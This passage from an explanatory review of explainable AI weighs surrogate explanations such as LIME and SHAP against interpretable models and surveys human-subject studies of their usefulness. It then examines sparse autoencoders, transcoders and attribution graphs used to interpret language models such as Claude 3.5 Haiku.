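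Different explanation methods also contradict one another. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) confirmed this for several kinds of model and data. Of the practitioners interviewed for the study, 84% had met such disagreements in their daily work. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either settled disagreements with an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

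The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they may answer different questions. SHAP compares an applicant with the average applicant, while another method may vary only the applicant's own savings. But practitioners who choose a method by preference are probably not matching it to their question. A dishonest company could also exploit the choice. Sullivan cites experiments in which researchers got LIME and SHAP to hide the feature that mattered most to a model's output.

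### Using a readable model from the start

Rudin thinks people put up with these problems because they wrongly believe that complex models are always more accurate. Her main counterexample is a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from the Broward County data. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if

- they are male and aged 18 to 20, or
- they are aged 21 to 23 and have two or three prior offences, or
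- they have more than three prior offences.

On that data, the list makes about as many errors of each kind as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. Clerical mistakes are also less likely with the short list. If each entry on a form has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

CORELS looks for the list that minimizes

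share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best rule list is hard in the worst case, but CORELS took less than a minute on the Broward County data.

Rudin also offers a reason to expect accurate simple models in many fields. Any limited dataset may have a large Rashomon set, which is the set of models nearly as accurate as the best one. If the set is large and varied enough, it probably includes a simple model. She notes in support that quite different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data.

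This makes simple models likely in some cases but never guarantees them. If an outcome depended on the parity of 20 bits and the data covered every combination of inputs equally, a decision tree that left out even one input would do no better than guessing. A large Rashomon set also means there is no single answer about which features matter, because equally accurate models may use different ones. A readable model therefore shows how it produces its own outputs, but not necessarily what drives the outcome.

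The evidence from tabular data mostly favours Rudin. The organizers of FICO's 2018 credit-scoring competition asked for black boxes with explanations, but readable models performed just as well, and an additive one won a prize. The additive model that Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia patients was about as accurate as a random forest. But the fair decision trees of Jo and colleagues were less accurate than the best complex models, and Eshbaugh's network clearly beat a plain linear model on insurance costs. An additive model with curves might have closed the gap on insurance costs, but it would need to be tested.

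Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces a black box for an important decision should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would force organizations to try those methods, and it would show how much accuracy the extra complexity adds. She also proposes a stricter rule that would ban a black box whenever an equally good interpretable model exists.

### Images, medicine and language

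For images, where a short list of rules about pixels would be useless, Rudin describes neural networks with a final layer that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. Such a network might identify a bird by matching its head and throat to those of a clay-colored sparrow, then adding up the weighted similarities. According to Rudin, these networks are about as accurate as the ones they are based on, and the comparisons are actual steps in the calculation. But the earlier layers still determine what counts as similar, and someone who sees two matching patches may not know whether the network matched them by colour, texture or something else.

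Grote accepts only part of Rudin's case in medicine. He distinguishes a strong version of her proposal, which would use simple models such as decision trees and regressions, from a moderate one, which builds readable components into deep networks. He doubts the strong version because the networks that matched specialists at reading medical images were all deep, and a decision tree is unlikely to replace them. He considers the moderate version the most promising way to deal with opacity in medicine.

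Grote's main example is a network that predicts whether a lump on a mammogram is cancerous. Radiologists marked the edges of lumps in some of the training images, and the network compares each new lump with typical edges it has learned. A doctor can see which region the network used and which earlier cases it matched to the lump. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the radiologists scored 0.91 and the network scored about 0.07 lower. Grote notes that it is unclear how well an unrestricted deep network would have done, so the study cannot show how much the readable component reduced accuracy. It is also unclear whether doctors make fewer mistakes when they use the network.

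He adds that built-in and after-the-fact explanations are hard to separate clearly. A component that highlights part of an image might sit inside the network's last layers or on top of them, and he asks whether being inside would by itself make its explanations more faithful. A component can reasonably be counted as built in if the output depends on it. If changing the similarity scores changes the diagnosis, the scores are part of how the network reached it, whereas a surrogate fitted afterwards can change completely without affecting any diagnosis.

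If a readable model is less accurate, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up. Grote would rather have a model that performs steadily across hospitals, and whose workings doctors know reasonably well, than one that does very well in some conditions and fails badly in others. He acknowledges that this is partly a value judgment, and that new architectures could widen the accuracy gap.

A bank can replace its network with a scorecard and compare the results within days, but someone who needs a large language model has no comparable alternative yet. Gao and colleagues trained sparse transformers with circuits that a person can follow, but these models need far more computation than ordinary models of the same ability.

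## Whether surrogate explanations help people

How faithfully a surrogate describes a network may not determine whether it helps a loan officer make better decisions. Only experiments with people can show whether it helps, and the right experiment depends on what the explanation is for.

### What to measure for each purpose

| Purpose | What to measure | What the comparison group should see |
|---|---|---|
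| Predicting the model's next output | How often people predict the output correctly, including when the model is wrong | The same inputs and outputs, without explanations |
| Noticing the model's errors | How many wrong outputs people reject, and how many right ones | The outputs alone |
| Deciding when to rely on the model | How accurate the final decisions are | The outputs alone; the accuracy of people and model separately also matters |
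| Contesting a decision | How many wrong decisions people get overturned | The decision and the ordinary appeal procedure |
| Learning about the world | How well people judge new cases once the model is gone | The same cases, outputs and correct answers, without explanations |

A poorly chosen comparison group can make a useless explanation look useful. If a bank gives some officers the network's advice with an explanation and gives other officers neither, the advice alone may account for any improvement.

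The accuracy of people's decisions can also be a misleading measure of whether explanations help. Suppose the network is right about 80 of 100 applications, and officers accept its advice 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. They make 64 correct decisions by accepting good advice and 4 by rejecting bad advice, for a total of 68. Now suppose explanations only make the advice more persuasive, so that officers accept 90% of it. The total rises to 72 + 2 = 74, although the officers now catch half as many of the network's errors. To detect over-reliance, which means accepting advice that should have been rejected, researchers therefore have to count responses to right and wrong advice separately.

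### Predicting the model's next output

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict the outputs of two neural networks. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics.

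In one test, participants studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the other test, they saw an input and its output and predicted the output for an altered version of the input, first without an explanation and then with one. The network was wrong on half of the original inputs, so participants could not do well just by giving the right answer.

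The table combines both tests. Without explanations, participants predicted 62.7% of the outputs correctly for reviews and 70.7% for census data.

| Explanation | Change for reviews (percentage points) | Change for census data (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor, a list of rules that holds near the case | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Similar known case, from a network built to compare cases | +3.7 | +1.7 |
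| Step-by-step changes that flip the output | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's effect on the census data was statistically significant (p = 0.014). This is only moderate evidence, because ten independent comparisons would produce at least one result this strong about 13% of the time if no explanation had any effect. The estimates are also imprecise, so some of the other methods may help. However, participants answered the same questions twice, and practice could have improved their second attempt.

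One film review shows how a local surrogate can fail. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" changed the output to negative. LIME had given each of its five listed words a weight below 0.04, compared with a constant of 0.91, so its explanation didn't suggest that the changes would matter. After seeing one of the explanations, only 7 of 13 participants predicted the change.

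Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more accurate predictions. A company that asks its customers whether they like its explanations may therefore learn little about whether the explanations work.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, compared explained black boxes with models people can read directly. They recruited 168 people who worked in education, who saw models that predicted which students would fail, and 168 who worked in real estate, who saw models that predicted which houses were worth at least $645,000. Each participant saw one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one random forest, with or without a SHAP explanation. Everyone also saw how important each feature was to the model overall.

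Participants had to predict the model's output for one case and name its most important feature. On average, they did about as well with the random forests as with the readable models, and they found the readable models more confusing. Many who saw a tree said the feature at its root was the most important, even when it wasn't.

The study provides less evidence about SHAP than about readable models. People in education predicted outputs best when they had the random forest without a SHAP explanation, while people in real estate did best when they had the random forest with one. No group saw the cases without any information about the model, so the study can't rule out that participants predicted many outputs from their knowledge of schools or houses. Some participants also misread the question about the most important feature as a question about the case in front of them. The study doesn't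 support the claim that a readable model is always easier for its users, but it also doesn't show that a random forest is equally easy to understand.

### Noticing errors

People may fail to notice a fault in a model if its surrogate doesn't show it. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 41 law students whether they would trust a model enough to use it for bail decisions. The model used race and gender. Of those who saw the model itself, 9% trusted it, compared with 88% of those who saw a surrogate that left out race and gender and included features the students considered relevant. That surrogate agreed with the model on 98% of test cases.

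Each group had only about ten people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is very large. Among students who saw an equally close surrogate that did include race and gender, trust was 10%. The students' trust evidently depended on which features the surrogate showed them, and fidelity does not measure that. The surrogate that refused renters had the same flaw, but here real people drew the wrong conclusion.

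Another six students could explore several explanations of the same model, and only one student trusted the model. This result is promising, but the sample is very small. It suggests that a bank should let an auditor choose which explanations to examine instead of providing only one.

Explanations don't reliably help people spot a single wrong output either. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, cites an experiment in which feature-based explanations did not help people detect when a model had misclassified online comments as toxic or harmless. Showing people the model itself may not help. In three of four experiments by Goldstein and colleagues, seeing the model's coefficients made participants worse at correcting its overestimate of an apartment's price.

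### Deciding when to rely on a model

Most experiments give people a model's advice and measure the accuracy of their final decisions. Haag's meta-analysis combines 33 such studies, all on classification. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a g of 0.1 means a difference of one point.

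People who received advice with explanations did better than people who received no help (g = 0.52), but only slightly better than people who received the same advice without explanations. The table shows the second comparison, which covers 7,706 people.

| Studies included | Effect of adding explanations (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
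| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Credit or importance for each feature | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Changes that would flip the output | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The weaker studies reported larger effects, so the true average is probably below 0.09 and may be zero. The row for feature credits combines LIME and SHAP with heatmaps that don't use a surrogate, and Haag does not separate them. The differences between the three types of explanation were not statistically significant.

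*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments to test whether a person with a model does better than either alone. On average, the pair did better than the person alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference.

How well people and a model did together depended on which was more accurate alone. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the model 73%, and the two together 69%. In an experiment with the same design that used pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the model 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the model.

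The hotel result also shows that a poor joint score is not in itself evidence of over-reliance. People would have scored 73% by accepting all of the model's advice, so on balance overriding it lowered their scores. Over-reliance does occur, however. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024), a review, cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's recommendations whether or not they were correct, and a study in which explanations reduced over-reliance in some situations. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, people often trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, without examining the explanation.

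### Where explanations have improved decisions

The average benefit is small, but it includes some clear successes. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), experts carried out real tasks with a model's help. In a manufacturing task, experts who saw heatmaps as well as the model's output had a median error rate one-fifth that of experts who saw only the output. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) also found a benefit in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology reports*, in which 4,302 people recruited online classified reports as normal or abnormal.

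Results from doctors are mixed:

- In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), adding explanations to a model's advice did not significantly improve the accuracy of 116 clinicians.
- In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with advice alone to 82.7% with explanations. Of these dermatologists, 34 improved and 20 got worse.
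- *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with a model's advice and 88.5% with added heatmaps. The last increase was not statistically significant.

None of these three studies tested a surrogate like LIME, but the same review describes a trial that did. In it, 118 people who were not medical experts each received one of three kinds of explanation. Those shown images altered to change the model's output scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction than those shown LIME explanations. However, the trial measured these with questionnaires, and Hase and Bansal's results are a reason not to treat such answers as evidence that an explanation is useful.

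One explanation for the mixed results is that people benefit only from information they don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably helped people detect deceptive texts. They hardly helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they added little to what readers could already work out. Readers already know that "terrible" is negative, but few know which words liars favour. By the same reasoning, a heatmap is most useful when it points to a small defect that the inspector would have missed.

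Another possibility is that people have to learn when an explanation signals a mistake. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had used. In most of the experiments, participants never found out whether their decisions were right. The reanalysis again compared people who had a model's help with the better of the two alone:

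| Participants received | Estimates | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and the correct answers | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations only | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

When participants received no explanations, learning the correct answers made no clear difference. The pattern fits the idea that people can use explanations once they have found out which ones to distrust. However, it comes from comparing studies that may differ in other ways, and no study varied whether participants learned the answers. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary this.

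Even if they are right, some users could not benefit. A factory inspector may discover a mistake within minutes, but a loan officer may wait years to learn whether an applicant repays, and never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

Explanations could also help people recognize their own limits. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts made predictions and could delegate any of them to a model. Those who first received an explanation of the model's overall logic judged their own ability more accurately. Accurate self-assessment is useful for deciding when to delegate, even if the explanation does not expose any particular error.

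### Contesting decisions and learning about the world

None of these experiments measured whether explanations help people overturn wrong decisions. Hase and Bansal's test with altered inputs comes closest, because an applicant who wants to know what to change faces a similar problem. LIME raised accuracy on that test by 5.3 percentage points, but the increase was not statistically significant. The bank can check a proposed change by running the network on the altered inputs. However, an applicant who thinks the network used false information needs to see the recorded inputs, which a surrogate may not show.

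There is also little evidence about whether people learn from explanations. Haag describes a 2023 investment task in which explanations changed how people weighed information and sometimes made their decisions worse. This shows that people draw lessons from explanations, but not that the lessons are correct. A surrogate makes the problem worse because an error may come from the network or from the surrogate's description of it. Haag excluded studies that gave explanations after a task to help people with later tasks, so the small average effect does not cover that kind of teaching.

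### Finding faults during development

A common defence of surrogates is that they help developers even if they don't help end users. A developer has more time than a loan officer and can check a suspected fault directly, so a method that is often wrong can still help if it sometimes points to a real fault.

The clearest case involving a surrogate is the classifier of messages about atheism and Christianity. LIME showed that it relied on words in the message headers, and a developer could confirm this by deleting the headers and running the classifier again.

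The misleading asthma rule and the Covid-19 networks that relied on text markers support using simple models or explanations for debugging, but not surrogates in particular. The program that produced the asthma rule learned it directly from patient data, whereas a surrogate would have learned from a neural network's outputs.

Explanations can also mislead developers. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a strange explanation doesn't show whether the fault is in the model or in the explanation itself. A plausible explanation can also hide a fault, as it did for the law students. Published cases tend to be successes and don't record how much time developers spent looking for faults that did not exist.

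To test fairly whether surrogates help with debugging, researchers could plant known faults in several models. They would give surrogates to some developers, while others could only run the models on inputs of their choice. They would then compare how many real faults and false alarms each group reported in the same time. Until someone runs such a test, the case for surrogates in debugging rests on individual discoveries. That case is reasonable, because the discoveries are real and checking a suspected fault usually takes little effort.

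### A verdict for each purpose

- **Predicting outputs:** LIME may help with tabular data. There is no good evidence that it helps with text, and anyone who can run the model should do that instead.
- **Noticing errors:** A single surrogate is not a safe basis for approving a model, because it can leave out the feature that makes the model unacceptable. Developers can still use surrogates to find suspicions to test.
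- **Deciding when to rely on a model:** Adding explanations to advice has little average benefit. An organization should expect one only if the explanations tell its staff something new, and should check this in a trial against advice alone.
- **Contesting decisions:** The benefit is unproven. Access to the recorded inputs and to the model's output for a proposed change would serve applicants better.
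- **Learning about the world:** People do change their beliefs in response to explanations, but the evidence does not show that surrogates make those beliefs more accurate.

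## Replacement models inside language models

The surrogates in these experiments imitate only a model's outputs. Researchers who study large language models also build surrogates that imitate the activity inside the network. They call these replacement models because each one can replace part of the network while the rest runs as usual. Matching internal activity is a stricter requirement than matching outputs. A surrogate that refuses renters can make the same decisions as a network that refuses recent movers, but it would have more trouble reproducing the activity in the network's hidden layers.

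### Sparse autoencoders

Partway through a language model, each token is represented by a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called an activation. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which nearly every value is zero, and then rebuilds the original from it. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the two steps as

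f = ReLU(W<sub>enc</sub>·x + b<sub>enc</sub>)

x̂ = W<sub>dec</sub>·f + b<sub>dec</sub>

where x is the activation, f is the long list and x̂ is the reconstruction. Researchers call each value in f a feature, in the hope that it corresponds to something the network itself has learned. The aim is to undo superposition.

Suppose an autoencoder encodes and decodes with the three directions that stored three features in two neurons, A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). It has no biases and receives the activation (−1, 1.73).

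1. It multiplies the activation by each direction and adds up the products, which gives −1, 2 and −1.
2. The ReLU turns these into 0, 2 and 0, so only B is active.
3. It decodes by multiplying B's direction by 2, which gives back (−1, 1.73), apart from rounding.

Training adjusts the weights to minimize

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the values in f

The penalty λ pushes most values to zero but also shrinks the rest. With λ = 0.1, the perfect reconstruction has a loss of 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If B's value were 1.95 instead of 2, the squared error would be 0.0025 and the penalty 0.195, for a slightly lower total of 0.1975. Training therefore favours feature values that are too small. A common alternative, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest values for each token.

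Real autoencoders have thousands or millions of features. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of autoencoders covering every layer of five Gemma 3 models.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes the activity at one point in the network but not how the next layer uses it. A transcoder imitates one of the network's MLP layers. It receives the same input as the layer and learns to produce the same output, again using only a few active features at a time.

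*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a version called a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the explanation. For one prompt about capital cities, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, and the cross-layer version merged them. The result is easier to read, but it leaves out intermediate steps if the original network really does work through several.

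The Anthropic researchers trained these transcoders on a small 18-layer language model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active for each token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, of which an average of 235 were active.

To trace one response, researchers build a "local replacement model" for that prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this model keeps the attention patterns and the rescaling of activations fixed at their values in the original network, and adds a correction at each layer for the transcoder's errors. With these corrections, it matches the original network exactly on that prompt. This match isn't evidence that the transcoder is good, because the corrections would produce the same match even if the transcoder always output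 zero.

The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the possible next tokens. The strength of each arrow is the activation of the feature it starts from multiplied by the weight of the connection, so a feature with an activation of 3 adds 1.5 to the next feature's total through a connection with a weight of 0.5. A full graph can have millions of arrows. An algorithm removes about nine tenths of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, and researchers then group similar features by hand.

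In one example, the small model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote the letters D, A and G in the right positions, and these lead to features that promote "DAG".

### How much performance is lost

One way to test a replacement model is to insert it without any corrections and measure how much worse the network gets at predicting text. In the second half of 2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders at a single layer usually reduced a language model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. The best result Bushnaq knew of came from OpenAI's 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) also cites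 this result, in which GPT-4 with the autoencoder inserted did about as well as a model trained with 10% as much computation.

Bushnaq argued that a common measure, "loss recovered", makes autoencoders look better than this. It compares the damage from the autoencoder with the damage from deleting the activations. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 3 with the autoencoder and to 13 with the activations deleted. The autoencoder has then recovered 1 − 1/11 = 91% of the loss, even though a rise from 2 to 3 makes the model much less capable. One reply to Bushnaq accepted this but suggested that autoencoders could still be useful, and that researchers should judge them by how much they help with practical tasks.

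In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found a problem with another common measure, "variance explained", which is meant to show how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations. In many language models, a few extremely large values put most of the variation in one direction. If that direction accounts for 999 of every 1,000 units of variation, an autoencoder can reproduce it perfectly, miss a third of the remaining variation, and still explain 99.97% of the total. Similarly, autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

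Delisle and Tan also trained autoencoders with this direction removed and added it back afterwards. Where the direction dominated, inserting these autoencoders damaged the model's predictions up to 44% less than inserting ordinary ones. That figure compares two kinds of autoencoder, so it does not show whether Bushnaq's estimate still holds.

Replacing every MLP layer at once is harder, because each layer's errors affect the next. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model reproduced that model's most likely next token on only 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but on prompts written for the study's own tasks.

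### Random networks and repeated training

A replacement model might also have readable features that do not reflect anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, which had therefore learned nothing. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description and then used it to judge which marked words in a text had activated the feature.

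In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, and the reconstruction scores were often similar. The gap between random and trained networks was wider in small models. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model fresh random numbers every time a word appeared, and the descriptions then did little better than chance.

A likely reason is that a random network still represents the same word in a similar way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "serendipitous" even if the network has learned nothing about the word. In trained networks, however, features from later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in random networks they still responded to only one or a few. Autoencoders can therefore pick up the effects of training, but a high score for readable descriptions is not evidence that they have.

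Another test is to train the replacement twice on the same network, from different random starting values. Delisle and Tan ranked an autoencoder's features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in a second autoencoder, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. Many different combinations of features can rebuild the direction with most of the variation, and the two autoencoders had found different ones.

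This fault is largely fixable. When Delisle and Tan left that direction out of training, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models, but only 44% to 68% of all features did. Anyone who explains a model's behaviour using a feature from a single autoencoder should at least check that it also appears in a second one.

Transcoders have a similar problem. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of a Gemma 3 model. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 appeared in both, and nearly half of those were close copies of single neurons. The number of shared features was therefore about the same as the number of neurons in the layer, which is 20,480 if the positive and negative sides of each neuron count separately.

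In Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests, keeping only the most active neurons and adding one trained linear map reproduced the original model's predictions more closely than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. Ameisen and colleagues, who did not add a linear map, had found neurons worse than transcoders on every measure. Transcoders still have an advantage for narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while single neurons almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original network represents such features, which is a concern if the goal is to explain the network and not just the text.

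### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A simplified model that closely matches the original on familiar text may not match it on new text. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order, using 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the numbers that determine attention, for example by compressing them to a few dimensions or sorting them into clusters.

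With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original still did almost perfectly, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. A researcher who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handles new patterns. Another simplification, which let the model attend to only one earlier token, did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting.

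In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues trained larger models on Java code and found that simplified versions matched them less well on other programming languages than on Java. The gap was largest where the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention component reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in other languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference to how well the simplified versions matched the originals.

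A simplification can miss a feature because the network represents it only weakly. In an experiment in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a network had learned one easy feature and one hard one. Keeping only the two directions in which its representations varied most preserved the easy feature perfectly, but with fewer than four directions the network did no better than chance on the hard one.

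Sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which were not among these simplifications, can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. In *Circuit-Diff* (2026), researchers changed one fact stored in a model and kept using the old transcoder. The replacement score, which measures how much of the output the graph traces to the prompt instead of to error nodes, fell by about 0.3 on prompts about that fact but hardly changed on prompts about related facts. An auditor using an old transcoder would therefore have the least information about the part of the model that had changed, although the larger errors could alert them to the change.

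### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Only the company that runs a closed model can insert an autoencoder into it. Outsiders might instead study an open model that gives similar answers. *Surrogate Fidelity* tested this approach with 11 models, including GPT-4o and several open ones, on true-or-false questions about short passages. The researchers removed one sentence at a time and measured how much each model's confidence in its answer changed. The table shows the median r² between pairs of models, which is 1 if one model's values predict the other's perfectly and 0 if they do not help.

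| Questions included | Agreement in predictions | Agreement in the effect of removing a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Over all questions, the models agreed more about the answers than about which sentences mattered. Much of the agreement in predictions came from both models tending to answer "true" to true statements and "false" to false ones. This gap nearly disappeared among questions with the same correct answer, and it reversed where both models were right. When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, agreement on the effects fell to 0.168.

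Similar internal activity was no better a guide to which sentences affected a model's answer. The open models attended to much the same parts of the text, with a median r² of 0.904, but one model's attention predicted almost none of those effects in another model (0.002).

An open model is a better stand-in for a closed one on some prompts than on others. On the third of prompts where a single sentence gave the strongest support for the answer, the open model Qwen 2.5-14B correctly identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time. Guessing would have been right 29% of the time, and choosing by word overlap 63%. On the remaining prompts, Qwen was right 47% of the time. An outsider with access to a closed model's probabilities can run the removal test directly on that model, which is safer than assuming that an open model relies on the same sentences.

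### Checking the original network

The best evidence for replacement models comes from experiments in which researchers use one to form a hypothesis and then test that hypothesis on the original network. For example, Ameisen and colleagues' graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" had two separate paths to "basketball", one from the words about sport and the other from the name. When they suppressed the features on either path in the original model, "basketball" became much less likely but the other path changed relatively little, as the graph predicted.

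Haiku's addition of 36 and 59 gave a more surprising result. The graph showed one path that worked out the last digit and others that estimated the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was unchanged, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. The experiments therefore supported the separation into paths but not this more detailed account of the last digit.

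Shabalin and Piotrowski found further support in another model, Llama-3.1-8B. When they removed the contributions of transcoder features that matched neurons already known to take part in addition, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. The method has also suggested more general mechanisms. Willison writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that a companion paper from Anthropic found that Haiku used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. Anthropic has since released open-source tools for tracing circuits, so outsiders can make and test such graphs on open models.

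Individual successes could be lucky choices, so Ameisen and colleagues also compared predicted and actual effects across many pairs of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is high enough to help choose which effects to test but too low to replace testing. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change but got much worse over later layers. The interventions were also a fairly lenient test, because they usually changed whole groups of features, kept attention fixed, and used the range of layers where the effect was largest.

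Keeping attention fixed is a serious limitation when the answer depends mainly on attention. Haiku was asked what year the Second World War ended and correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer back to the letter B in the list of options but did not show why Haiku chose 1945 over 1776 or 1865. Further investigation revealed three features that were active on correct options, and interventions confirmed that these mattered, but the researchers still could not explain how Haiku had recognized the correct date.
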